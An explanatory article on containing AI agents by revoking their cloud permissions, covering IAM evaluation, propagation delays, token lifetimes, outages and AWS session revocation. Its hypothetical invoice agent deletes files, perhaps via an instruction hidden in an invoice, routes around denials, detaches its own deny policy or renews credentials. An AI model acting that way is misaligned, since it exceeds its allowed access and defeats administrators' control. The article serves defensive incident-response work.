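# Revoking AI Agents' Cloud Permissions During Incidents

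## How a cloud decides whether an agent may act

A cloud provider rents out storage, computing power and other services, which customers operate by sending requests over the internet. Identity and access management (IAM) is the system that records who may do what in a customer's account and checks each request against that record. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud each run their own version and use different terms, but a request passes through much the same stages on all three, whether it comes from a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

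An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Inside a cloud account, most of those tools work by sending requests, such as to read a file, start a machine or delete a record. An account administrator can therefore restrict the agent, even while it is running, by withdrawing the permissions its requests need. How quickly this takes effect, and how much else it disrupts, depends on the path a request takes.

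Suppose a company keeps scanned invoices in Amazon S3, the AWS file storage service. An agent reads the invoices, enters the amounts in the company's books and deletes duplicates. Then it starts deleting originals. The model may have mistaken them for duplicates, or it may have followed an instruction that somebody hid in the text of an invoice. Either way, each deletion resulted from a request that AWS received, checked and allowed.

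### From credential to answer

The agent first needs a credential, which is data that proves who is calling. The identity behind the credential is the principal, which can be a user, a role, a service account (Google's term for the identity of a program) or an agent identity. On AWS, a program usually acts through a role, which AWS's *Identity and Access Management* defines as an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials. Google Cloud instead defines a role as a collection of permissions, which an administrator grants to a principal. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, uses the word the same way.

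AWS credentials are either long-term or temporary. A long-term key, such as an IAM user's access key, has no expiry date and works until somebody deactivates or deletes it. Temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, and AWS recommends them over long-term keys. The company has assigned a role to the virtual machine that runs the invoice agent, so the agent's software gets temporary credentials automatically from a metadata service on the machine. A program elsewhere would instead call the AssumeRole operation and receive an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. AWS requires the session token in every call made with these credentials. Nobody can extend temporary credentials past their original expiry, so the program has to request new ones. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, it can do so only while it still has permission to request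 them.

To delete a file, the agent's tool writes a request that names the action and the file. The tool then derives a signing key from its secret key, which it never sends, and uses the signing key to calculate a signature from the request's contents. The signing key is valid for one service in one region on one day. The AWS service repeats the calculation when the request arrives. If the two signatures match, the request came from a holder of the secret key and nobody altered it on the way. AWS also rejects most requests that arrive more than five minutes after their time stamp, so an eavesdropper has little chance to resend an old one.

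Microsoft and Google rely mainly on access tokens. An access token is a signed, time-limited credential that a program obtains from the provider's identity service and presents with each request. (Microsoft counts such tokens as credentials, while Google uses that word only for the proof a program exchanges for a token.) Google Cloud compares a token to a hotel key. The guest shows documents once, at the desk, and the key then opens the guest's room and the guest lift but no other room. Most access tokens are bearer tokens. Like a hotel key, a bearer token grants access to whoever has it, however they got it, as Google Cloud's *Token types* warns.

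Authentication, described so far, establishes which principal is calling. Authorisation separately determines whether that principal may do what it asks. On AWS, the principal making the request is the role session, which is narrower than the role (AWS, 2025). A role session is one period of access under one set of temporary credentials, and it has its own name, so two agents that use the same role can appear as two callers.

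AWS next assembles what it calls the request context: the action, the file, the principal and its policies, the network address and time of the call, and any labels on the resource. It compares this with the policies that apply. A policy is a document that lists actions to allow or refuse on particular resources. The invoice agent's role might carry this one:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
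    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

AWS's *How IAM works* gives the rules for this decision. AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user, the owner login with full access. A policy statement that allows the action overrides this default, unless a limit set elsewhere does not also permit the action. One such limit is a service control policy (SCP), which an organisation applies to its accounts to cap what their principals can do. An explicit deny, a statement that refuses the action, overrides any number of statements that allow it. AWS's code checks for an explicit deny first and refuses the request as soon as it finds one.

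An administrator can stop the deletions through policy in two ways. The first is to remove `s3:DeleteObject` from the list above, so that AWS refuses deletions by default again. AWS calls this an implicit deny, and it is the weaker option because any other policy that allows the action overrides it. For example, if a policy on the storage itself grants deletion directly to the agent's session, AWS allows the request even though the role's own policy no longer does. The second way is to add a statement whose effect is "Deny", which overrides both a grant on the storage and any grant that a colleague adds later. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* covers the case of a later grant. The agent can still read invoices with either method.

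Azure and Google Cloud make this decision in similar ways. In Azure, an administrator gives access by creating a role assignment, which joins a principal, a role and a scope (the set of resources it covers), and removes access by deleting the assignment. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* explains that when a request arrives, Azure looks up the role assignments and deny assignments for the resource. If a deny assignment applies, Azure refuses the request. Otherwise, it checks that one of the caller's roles includes the action and that any attached conditions hold. Google describes three stages: whether the principal is eligible to access the resource, whether a deny policy blocks it, and whether an allow policy grants the permission. Google says its system evaluates all three at once and refuses the request if the principal fails any of them.

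### Where the decision happens

The administrator's change and the agent's request go to different parts of IAM. The control plane accepts changes to identities and policies. The data plane authenticates and authorises each request using its own copy of those identities and policies. AWS has one IAM control plane for all its commercial regions, in Northern Virginia, and an independent data plane in every region. AWS describes the data plane as essentially a read-only replica.

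Suppose the invoices are stored in Frankfurt. The administrator's new deny goes to the control plane in Virginia, but the agent's next delete request goes to the data plane in Frankfurt. Frankfurt is the enforcement point, where AWS allows or refuses the request, and the deny has no effect there until Frankfurt's copy includes it. Google Cloud likewise warns that a change to its IAM records may take time to affect access checks. An administrator who sees "policy saved" knows only that the control plane has accepted the change.

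### Disabling an identity and removing its permissions

An administrator can cut off an agent by disabling its identity or by removing its permissions. Disabling the identity affects authentication. The administrator deactivates a key or stops the identity service from issuing new tokens to the agent. Removing permissions affects authorisation, so the agent can still prove who it is, but the cloud refuses requests that need those permissions. Either method can stop an agent that is deleting resources, but they can take effect at quite different times. A cloud may authenticate a program once and accept the result for an hour, while it checks authorisation on every request.

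In Azure, an agent can keep acting after an administrator blocks its identity. Suppose an agent runs under a service principal, the identity of an application in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service. It obtains an access token at 20:00 and starts deleting files. At 20:05 an administrator blocks the service principal with a Conditional Access policy, a rule that Entra applies at sign-in. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities*, such a policy applies only when the service principal requests a token, and the agent already has one. Microsoft gives tokens a random default lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes, so the agent can go on deleting files until some time between 21:00 and 21:30 unless something else rejects the token early. If the administrator had deleted the agent's role assignment instead, the token would still have identified the agent correctly,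 but Azure would have refused the deletions as soon as the change reached the enforcement point.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. But AWS evaluates their permissions at every request, so changing the policy has the same effect as revoking them. For this reason, AWS generally advises deleting or modifying the policies during a security event and leaving the identity alone. Long-term keys are a partial exception because AWS verifies a signature on each call, so deactivating a key doesn't have to wait for anything to expire.

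Removing an agent's permissions may not end its access immediately or completely. An Azure token lists the groups its holder belonged to when Entra issued it, so removing the invoice agent from a group that gave it access may have no effect until the agent needs a new token. An agent that loses one permission also keeps its identity, any access its other policies grant, and the ability to renew its credentials. An administrator who wants to shut the agent out entirely therefore has reason to disable its identity as well as remove its permissions.

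### What changes when the program is an agent

These permission checks predate AI agents and work the same way whatever software makes the request. A conventional clean-up script follows steps written in advance, so an engineer can read the code and know which request comes next. An agent's model instead chooses each action based on what has just happened, including whether its last request was refused.

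If AWS refuses the script's delete request, the script stops or tries the same call again. An agent told to clear out duplicates may look for another way to do it. It could overwrite the file with an empty one, set a storage rule that makes old files expire, or hand the job to another program that runs under a different role. Each of these needs its own permission. The narrow policy shown earlier grants none of them, but many real roles are much broader. An agent could do this without ill intent if it treats the refusal as an ordinary obstacle. An administrator who denies only `s3:DeleteObject` may therefore not prevent the loss of the files.

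The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do during any delay in revoking its permissions. At ten deletions a second, an invented but modest rate for software, an agent removes 600 files in a minute and 36,000 in an hour. A model that deliberates before each deletion is slower, but it can reach that rate by writing and running a loop.

The decision also depends on whose identity the agent is using. Agents often act on behalf of a person. In the arrangement Microsoft describes for this, the token keeps the user's identity and names the agent's "blueprint", the template behind the agent, as the acting party. Such an agent may have all of its user's permissions. Google Cloud's *Identity and Access Management (IAM)* therefore promotes a control that narrows an agent's access from the user's full delegated permissions. Other agents share an identity with other software. Every application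 on an AWS virtual machine can use the credentials of the machine's role, so if a backup job runs beside the invoice agent, a deny on that role also stops the backups. Giving each agent a separate identity avoids much of this difficulty, provided somebody set it up before the incident.

### Containment, and why IAM suits it

Containment is the stage of incident response that stops further harm before anyone has repaired the cause. The usual reference is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which was revised for the first time since 2012. The 2012 edition divided the work into four phases, one of which groups containment with eradication and recovery. People still refer widely to these phases, according to Portland State University's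 *Incident Response*. For the invoice agent, containment means stopping the deletions, eradication means finding and removing the planted instruction or faulty prompt, and recovery means restoring the files from a backup.

AWS repeats NIST's criteria for choosing a containment strategy, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of services, the time and resources the strategy takes, and how long it has to last. Changing permissions does fairly well on these. It takes one command from someone with the right access. The virtual machine keeps running, so its memory and logs remain available to investigators. The company can keep reading its invoices, and the administrator can remove the deny once the cause is clear. Shutting the machine down would also stop the agent, but whatever was in the machine's memory would be lost.

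The stronger advantage of IAM is that it operates outside the agent. It can refuse a request even if the model ignores an instruction to stop and nobody understands why it went wrong. The administrator needs control only of the account that holds the files, not access to the model, which may well run on another company's servers. However, IAM can also permit changes to IAM itself, and AWS gives modifying group membership as an example of what an authorised principal may do. If the invoice agent's role includes permission to edit policies, the agent may be able to detach the deny policy that was meant to stop it.

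## How a revocation reaches the point of enforcement

To stop the invoice agent's deletions, the administrator adds a statement to its role that denies `s3:DeleteObject`. This change is itself a request to AWS, so AWS first checks that the administrator may edit the role. The control plane in Northern Virginia then stores the new policy and returns a success message, but the agent's deletions in Frankfurt still succeed at that point.

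IAM then copies the change to its data plane in each region that the company has enabled. Within a region, AWS spreads the data plane over at least three physically separate Availability Zones so that access checks continue if one fails. IAM is eventually consistent, meaning that a change reaches every copy after a delay, and some copies change before others. Frankfurt might refuse a deletion while Ireland still allows one, so a single refused request doesn't prove that the revocation is complete.

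Once Frankfurt's copy includes the deny, AWS refuses the agent's next delete request. The revocation window is the time from the administrator's command to the last request that still succeeds. It can last seconds or more than an hour, depending on the provider and how the service checks access.

A service control policy passes through one more stage. AWS Organizations holds the policy but, according to AWS's *Appendix A*, has only a control plane, in Northern Virginia, and no data plane of its own. It relies on IAM's data plane to evaluate the policy along with everything else that applies to a request.

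### Four ways to check access

AWS uses a live check, which looks up the caller's permissions at every request. This requires AWS to keep an up-to-date copy of every customer's policies close to every service.

A self-contained token instead carries the permissions inside it, usually as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text. The service checks the signature against the issuer's public key and reads the expiry time and permissions without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the service cannot detect that someone has withdrawn the access. This is why the blocked service principal in the earlier Azure example kept its access. However, Azure combines the two methods, because it still looks up role assignments at each request.

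With token introspection, the service checks with the issuer whether a token is still valid. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most access tokens, defines an endpoint for these checks. Introspection suits opaque tokens, which are random strings that are meaningless without the issuer's records. A revocation takes effect at the service's next check. However, every call needs an extra network round trip, and the service can't properly authorize calls when the issuer is unavailable. Caching each result for a minute, for example, reduces the load, but a revoked agent may keep its access for that long. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a post on the security firm ERNW's blog Insinuator, reports that Entra doesn't offer introspection because Microsoft considers a round trip for every call too expensive at its scale.

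OAuth 2.0 also defines a revocation request, which a program sends to tell the issuer to cancel a token. The request informs only the issuer, so a service that checks self-contained tokens locally will keep accepting a canceled one. A draft specification described a public list of revoked tokens that services could download at intervals, but it expired without becoming a standard.

The fourth design keeps the self-contained token, but when something changes, the issuer sends a message to the services that accept its tokens, and they stop accepting the affected ones. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains identity standards, has published a common format for this called the Shared Signals Framework. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications*, explains that the framework lets a transmitter and a receiver agree on which events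 to exchange, about whom and by what means. The messages are signed security event tokens sent asynchronously, so the transmitter doesn't wait for a reply.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events for the framework, including one for a revoked session. That event can identify a single session or cover every session that matches a combination of user, device and organisation. Another event reports a change to a detail inside a token, such as the holder's role, so it suits an agent that loses one permission but keeps the rest. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so an AI agent can be the subject of an event. A message can also state when the revocation happened, which lets the receiver work out how late the message arrived. However, the event definitions set no deadline for delivery and leave it to the receiver to cut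 off access.

The OpenID Foundation's members approved the framework and the profile as final specifications on 2 September 2025, according to the foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*. Their texts can no longer change. A companion document, the CAEP Interoperability Profile, is still a draft. Comments during its public review led the working group to decide on 15 September 2026 to revise it and restart the review process, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The new reviews take 75 days and the vote another 14, so approval can't come before mid-December 2026. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) builds on the CAEP design, but a final specification doesn't oblige any cloud service to send or accept these events.

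### Calculating the exposure

The revocation window leaves out the time before anyone gives the command. The whole period during which an agent can do harm, its exposure, has three parts:

```
exposure = detection and decision time
         + time for the change to be accepted
         + slowest relevant delay
```

Acceptance ends when the control plane has stored the change. For a live check, the remaining delay is propagation, the time the change takes to reach the service's copy of the policy. For a self-contained token, it is either the life left in the token or the delivery time of a revocation event, whichever is shorter, because either one ends the access. An agent that can reach several services or regions keeps some access until the slowest of them refuses it. In symbols, with *D* for detection and decision, *A* for acceptance and *d* for the delay at each of *n* enforcement points:

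```
E = D + A + max(d1, d2, ..., dn)

d = p           for a live check with propagation time p
d = min(r, e)   for a token with remaining life r and event delivery time e
```

If the service doesn't receive events, *e* is infinite and the delay is *r*. The four designs also behave differently when a service loses contact with the control plane or the issuer.

| Design | Delay after the change is accepted | If contact is lost |
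|---|---|---|
| Policy checked at each call | Propagation to the service's copy | Checks continue against the last copy |
| Self-contained token | Remaining life of the token | The token works until it expires |
| Introspection | Update of the issuer's record, plus any caching | The service must refuse all calls or accept unchecked tokens |
| Pushed events | Event delivery, or remaining token life if shorter | The event doesn't arrive and the token works until it expires |

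An agent that makes 5 calls a second would make 25 more calls after the administrator's command if the revocation window were 5 seconds, 600 if it were 2 minutes, and 18,000 if it were 60 minutes. These three windows are hypothetical.

Faster propagation matters less when people are slow to notice a problem. Suppose somebody takes ten minutes to notice and decide to act, by which time the agent has made 3,000 calls. Cutting the propagation window from 2 minutes to 5 seconds reduces the total from 3,600 to 3,025, a saving of 16 per cent, while noticing five minutes sooner would save 1,500 calls. With a 60-minute token, most of the exposure comes after the revocation command. The number of calls is only a rough guide to harm, since one call may delete a database and the next thousand may only read files.

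### Short leases

A lease is access that lapses unless its holder renews it, so a token that lasts an hour is a one-hour lease. The administrator can end the access by making the issuer refuse the next renewal, without notifying the services that accept the token.

If the refusal is equally likely to come at any point in a lease of length *L*, the time left averages *L*/2 and can't exceed *L*. With a ten-minute lease, the agent in the example makes 1,500 further calls on average and 3,000 at most.

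The average is a little too low because programs usually renew before their lease expires. If a program renews whenever *m* minutes are left, the remaining time lies between *m* and *L* and averages (*L* + *m*)/2. For a 60-minute lease renewed five minutes early, the average is 32.5 minutes. An agent that can request credentials at any time could renew constantly and always hold an almost full lease, so *L* is the safer figure to plan with. This period starts when the issuer begins refusing requests, which may be some time after the administrator's command.

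Short leases make every agent depend on the issuer. A thousand agents on one-hour leases need about 1,000 renewals an hour, and on five-minute leases they need 12,000. If agents renew only at the last moment, an issuer outage of length *T* cuts off roughly *T*/*L* of them, where *L* is the lease length, and all of them once *T* reaches *L*. A half-hour outage would stop about half the agents on one-hour leases and every agent on a five-minute lease. According to Insinuator, Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes but gave them up as a general remedy because they made services less reliable for users and still left some risk.

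AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how expired leases delayed recovery from a large outage that began late on 19 October 2025. In AWS's virtual machine service, EC2, a management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through a check every few minutes. A database failure stopped those checks, and the leases ran out over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines that were already running continued to run, but a server without a lease couldn't accept new ones. When the database recovered, so many servers needed new leases at once that the leases timed out before the system could finish setting them up. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and it took about three hours after the database recovered for every server to have a lease again. These leases govern servers, not an agent's permissions, but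 a large number of expired credentials could cause a similar rush of renewals.

### When the control plane fails

According to AWS, if a region loses contact with the IAM control plane, long-term access keys keep working there indefinitely. Programs can also still get temporary credentials from the region's AWS Security Token Service (STS) endpoint for at least 24 hours. But administrators may be unable to add, change or remove permissions, and changes they made shortly before contact was lost may not have taken effect.

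This is close to the worst combination for a revocation. The acceptance time in the formula, normally short, stretches to the end of the impairment. Short leases don't help if STS is the issuer, because during a day-long impairment an agent with hourly credentials can renew them about 24 times against records that still allow it. An agent making 5 calls a second can make 27,000 calls during a 90-minute impairment.

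AWS chose this behaviour deliberately and calls it static stability. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* describes it as continuing to operate normally, without needing any changes, while a dependency is down. (US-EAST-1 is AWS's Northern Virginia region.) Data planes are simpler than control planes and so fail less often. It makes sense for customers' files to stay available when only the control plane fails. Nearly every permission that was valid a minute ago is still valid now, so the last known answer is nearly always right. In a revocation, though, the last known answer is "allow", which the administrator is trying to change.

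AWS's advice to customers follows the same reasoning. *Appendix A* tells them not to rely on the IAM control plane in their recovery path, and AWS's *Global services* lists creating or updating roles and policies during a failover as a common mistake. This is sound advice for restoring a service, since a company can set up in advance the roles it will need. Containing an agent is harder to prepare for, because AWS's standard method of revocation is to change a policy.

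The administrator of the invoice agent could instead add the deny through a service control policy or on the storage itself. A service control policy depends on the Organizations control plane, which is also in Northern Virginia. According to AWS re:Post, changes to S3 storage policies depend on Northern Virginia too, even though the files are in Frankfurt. All three ways of adding a deny could therefore fail together. AWS also recommends a "break-glass" user, an emergency administrator whose permissions the company sets up beforehand and whose credentials it locks in a vault. This may get a responder into the account, but the responder still can't change a policy while the control plane is rejecting changes.

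Session tags could also be used to revoke an agent's access. A session tag is a label that a company's own identity provider attaches to a session when it begins, and policies can test for it. AWS recommends session tags for granting emergency administrator rights without editing a service control policy, but a company could also write a policy in advance that lets an agent act only if its session has an "active" tag. To revoke access, the company would stop attaching the tag, and the agent's next session would have no permissions. This requires no change to IAM, but the current session keeps its tag until it expires. The method works only if the agent has no other source of credentials, but the invoice agent gets its credentials from its virtual machine. The identity provider also has to keep working during the outage, which is less likely if it runs in the same region.

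Control-plane failures are uncommon, and an agent incident would rarely coincide with one by chance. But the two aren't fully independent, because a company that uses agents to diagnose and repair faults will have them at their busiest, perhaps with broad permissions, during an outage. Even a small failure can interfere with a revocation. Google Cloud lists an incident on 26 June 2023 in which customers couldn't add or remove project users through its web console for about an hour and a half.

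### The outages of June and October 2025

A check fails open if requests go through when it can't run, and fails closed if they don't. AWS's data plane instead keeps checking against old records, so an agent whose access someone has just tried to revoke still gets through, as if the check had failed open. Two outages in 2025 showed that a real cloud's behaviour can be mixed.

The AWS outage started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Two automated programs were updating the service's network address records in Northern Virginia. One was running late and overwrote a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set during a clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. From 11:51 p.m. until 1:25 a.m., sign-ins to the AWS console by IAM users failed more often than usual. Customers who signed in with the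 root user, and some who signed in through an outside identity provider, also got errors in other regions. STS in Northern Virginia had errors and delays until 1:19 a.m., and again for an hour and a half later that morning.

AWS's account refers to "IAM's impairment" but doesn't say how many policy changes failed or arrived late. The best evidence comes from Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used IAM user credentials couldn't run Redshift queries, because a defect made Redshift look up each user's groups through an IAM interface in Northern Virginia. If those lookups were failing, commands to change policies may well have failed too, though AWS doesn't confirm this.

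Existing virtual machines stayed healthy throughout, and AWS reports no general failure of authorisation outside Northern Virginia. An agent in Frankfurt could therefore have kept running under its existing permissions while the administrator who wanted to stop it was unable to sign in. An administrator with working credentials might have done better to stop the agent's machine, since AWS reports EC2 errors only in Northern Virginia. The AWS support console also locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m. It was supposed to bypass a system that holds account data if that system didn't respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't take effect.

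By contrast, a policy change that spread quickly triggered Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to Service Control, the program that checks incoming requests for authorisation, policy and quota. In May, Google had added code to Service Control that couldn't handle blank fields. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields went into the database, and replication copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the programs restarting there overloaded the same database.

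During that time Google's systems rejected many requests with a "service unavailable" error, whether or not the caller had permission. In effect, Service Control failed closed, and the outage accidentally contained some agents. The containment was poor because the errors were intermittent and virtual machines kept running, so an agent could still act on anything its own machine could reach. An administrator trying to remove a role would probably have met the same errors, since Google lists IAM among the affected products and customers had trouble with both the APIs and the web console. Detection was also harder because some customers lost monitoring that ran on Google Cloud, and Google's status page was down for about the first hour.

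The failure spread to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that kept part of its storage with an outside cloud provider. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. Its Access product, which controls who may log in to a company's internal applications, fails closed by design when it can't fetch a policy or a user's identity. According to the Cloudflare text that Code and Chaos (2025) reproduces, every identity-based login failed during the incident. But some remote command sessions were already active, and the system stopped saving logs of what users typed in them. A check at login may therefore fail closed without ending a session that began earlier, and investigators may find no record of what happened in that session.

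Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that its functions fail open, meaning that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. That is reasonable for quotas, where the worst result is that a customer briefly uses more than its share. For authorisation, it would mean letting through requests from agents whose access had been revoked, and the incident report doesn't specify which checks the promise covers. Google also promised to replicate global data in stages, with time to detect errors, even when there is a strong business need for near-instant consistency. But an administrator wants a revocation to spread as quickly as the blank fields spread around the world. If Google applied staged replication to IAM policies, a faulty change would do less damage, but a revoked agent would keep its access for longer in the last regions to receive the change.

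## Revocation on AWS

AWS can't recall temporary credentials, but it evaluates their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless by changing a policy. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes this as a way to "revoke" such credentials, but the procedure attaches a deny policy to the role and doesn't change the credentials themselves.

An agent that has lost every permission can still successfully call GetCallerIdentity, an operation that returns the identity whose credentials a program is using. The operation needs no permissions and works even when a policy explicitly denies it because, as AWS explains, a refusal would reveal the same information. A responder who uses this call to test a revocation could therefore wrongly conclude that the revocation has failed.

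### How long a session lasts

Credentials that nobody has blocked keep working until they expire, so session length limits the damage if every other measure fails. The default and maximum lengths depend on the kind of session, as AWS's comparison of the operations that issue credentials shows. One AWS page gives a default of 12 hours and a range of 15 minutes to 36 hours, while an AWS blog post on federated users (people who sign in through an outside identity provider) gives a default of one hour and a maximum of 12 hours.

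| How the session starts | Shortest | Longest | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller assumes a role | 15 minutes | The role's own maximum, up to 12 hours | 1 hour |
| An IAM user calls GetSessionToken or GetFederationToken | 15 minutes | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| The root user calls GetSessionToken or GetFederationToken | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

By default, a session lasts 12 hours if an IAM user creates it with a long-term key and one hour if an agent creates it by calling AssumeRole.

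A long session can continue after a company revokes the identity that started it. In an example from AWS, an employee assumes a role at 8 a.m. for 12 hours, and the company revokes his access in its identity provider at 9 a.m. He can still use AWS until 8 p.m., because AWS doesn't check the identity provider again during the session. An agent that signs in through an outside provider would keep its access in the same way.

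### Deactivating a long-term key

Some agents sign their requests with an IAM user's access key, for example because a developer put one in the agent's configuration. Deactivating the key makes AWS reject those requests. An IAM user can have two keys at once, according to Tenable's *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys*, so the administrator has to check for a second one. If deactivating a key stops the wrong program, the administrator can reactivate it.

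Deactivating a key doesn't end sessions that the agent has already created with it, which can last up to 36 hours (see the table above). *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes intruders who kept their access this way after responders had deactivated the original key. CrowdStrike advises responders to also attach an explicit deny-all policy to the user, which works because the sessions depend on the user's permissions. For an IAM user, AWS's automated containment runbook, AWSSupport-ContainIAMPrincipal, likewise attaches a deny policy in addition to disabling the keys and removing console access.

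A compromised root user key is harder to contain, and CrowdStrike warns that containment may not always be possible. AWS doesn't let anyone change the permissions of the root user, or of sessions that the root user created with GetSessionToken or GetFederationToken, though those sessions last an hour at most. A service control policy can restrict the root user in most accounts, which is one reason to prepare such a policy before an incident.

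### Denying everything to a role

The invoice agent works through a role, and a role can't have long-term credentials, so there is no key to deactivate. The most direct measure is a policy on the role that denies every action on every resource, such as AWS's ready-made AWSDenyAll. According to AWS, the change affects every session of the role, including those that began before it. The agent can still assume the role again and obtain new credentials, but the deny applies to those too.

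Attaching AWSDenyAll as an extra policy is safer than rewriting an existing one. A policy the company wrote may apply to several roles, and AWS advises checking which identities use it before editing it. An extra policy affects only the role it is attached to, and the administrator can detach it later without reconstructing the old permissions.

The main drawback is that every program using the role loses access, including the backup job that runs beside the invoice agent. In its guidance on agent permissions, AWS treats a dedicated role for each agent as the second of several maturity levels. At the lowest level, agents share keys and some roles, and there is "no revocation path". According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, AWS has also previewed identities that distinguish between agents sharing a role and can be used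 in policies. The preview covers only Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

A deny on one role also doesn't affect other roles. If the agent has already used its session to assume a second role (role chaining), the session in the second role continues under that role's policies.

### Refusing sessions by age

The IAM console also has a button labelled "Revoke active sessions". It attaches a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role, which denies everything to sessions that began before a certain time. An administrator can write the same policy by hand, following AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*:

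```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`aws:TokenIssueTime` is the time AWS created the credentials. AWS includes it in the request context whenever a program signs a request with temporary credentials. The deny statement applies if that time is before the cut-off, here 14:00.

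| Credentials | Earlier than 14:00? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session that began at 13:50 | Yes | AWS refuses all its requests |
| Session that began at exactly 14:00:00 | No | The deny doesn't apply |
| Session that began at 14:01 | No | The deny doesn't apply and the agent can work |
| Long-term key | It has no issue time | The deny doesn't apply |

The "Z" stands for Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and entering local time instead can make the policy miss sessions it should revoke. New York is four hours behind UTC in summer, so an administrator there who enters 14:00Z at 2 p.m. sets the cut-off at 10 a.m. local time, and every session issued in the past four hours continues.

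The button avoids this mistake by filling in the time itself. It sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future, because the agent might start or renew a session before the new policy reaches its region. Pressing the button at 13:59:30 sets a cut-off of about 14:00.

With a cut-off further in the future, AWS would refuse all of the role's existing sessions as soon as the policy took effect, because the condition compares the cut-off with the time a session began, not with the current time. It would also refuse any new session that started before the cut-off. AWS's post on federated users nevertheless suggests entering a future date to revoke access later, for instance when somebody is due to change teams.

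The ordinary cut-off, set at the present time, is meant for stolen credentials. AWS describes a user who accidentally exposes credentials from a long session to an outsider. The user can sign in again and carry on, but the outsider has only a copy of the old credentials and can't get new ones. Like the user, a misbehaving agent can get new credentials and carry on, because the company has given it a legitimate way to do so.

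Many agents receive new credentials without any decision by the model. AWS's *Update a role trust policy* explains that Amazon EC2, ECS, EKS and Lambda, which run most programs in AWS, supply temporary credentials and renew them automatically. The cut-off would therefore interrupt the invoice agent only until its virtual machine received the next set. An agent that uses AWS's command-line tool might stay blocked for longer, because the tool stores credentials and keeps using them until they expire. AWS publishes a one-line command that clears the stored credentials so that legitimate users can get back to work, but an agent with command-line access could run it too, perhaps as a routine attempt to fix an error.

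For a role, the AWSSupport-ContainIAMPrincipal runbook also attaches a deny policy that covers only sessions started before the containment. An administrator who runs it on the invoice agent's role and does nothing else should expect the agent to regain access by starting a new session.

### Stopping new sessions

To make a cut-off last, the administrator also has to stop the agent from assuming the role again. Every role has a trust policy, which sets out who may assume it and under what conditions. Removing a caller from the policy prevents it from starting new sessions but doesn't affect existing ones, so the cut-off is still needed. Without it, an agent that assumed the role for 12 hours just before the change could keep using it for nearly all of that time.

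For the invoice agent, the administrator should remove the entry that lets EC2 assume the role on behalf of virtual machines. This affects every machine that uses the role. The administrator should also look for entries that name the role itself or the whole account. According to AWS's *Update a role trust policy*, such an entry allows a session to assume its own role again. An agent with this right could keep starting new sessions before the old ones expired, without needing its virtual machine to supply another.

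The two changes have to happen in the right order, because a change to a trust policy also takes time to spread. Suppose the administrator edits the trust policy at 13:59 and presses the revoke button at 13:59:30, which sets the cut-off at 14:00. The edit reaches Frankfurt at 14:02. At 14:01 the agent assumes the role there under the old trust policy. Its new session started after the cut-off, so the agent can use it for its full length. Pressing the button again after 14:02 solves the problem, since AWS replaces the old cut-off with a new one. Writing the revocation policy by hand with a cut-off of 14:10 also works, but it blocks other callers' new sessions until then.

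The combination takes more work than AWSDenyAll and requires both `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which the revoke button needs, and permission to change the trust policy. However, it can let other users of the role regain access. If the agent and a billing program assume the role under separate entries in the trust policy, the cut-off interrupts both, but only the billing program can assume the role again.

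Some companies use their own program to assume the role and pass the credentials to the agent. That program can attach a session policy, which limits a session to some of the role's permissions. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* notes that a session policy takes effect as soon as the session begins, with no wait for a change to spread. The program could therefore give the agent almost no permissions at the next renewal, or refuse to renew the credentials. Neither step affects the credentials the agent already has.

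### Denying access at the resource

Removing permissions from the role doesn't revoke access granted by a resource's own policy, so AWS advises administrators to add an explicit deny to that policy as well. This deny matters less if the role already has AWSDenyAll, which overrides such a grant.

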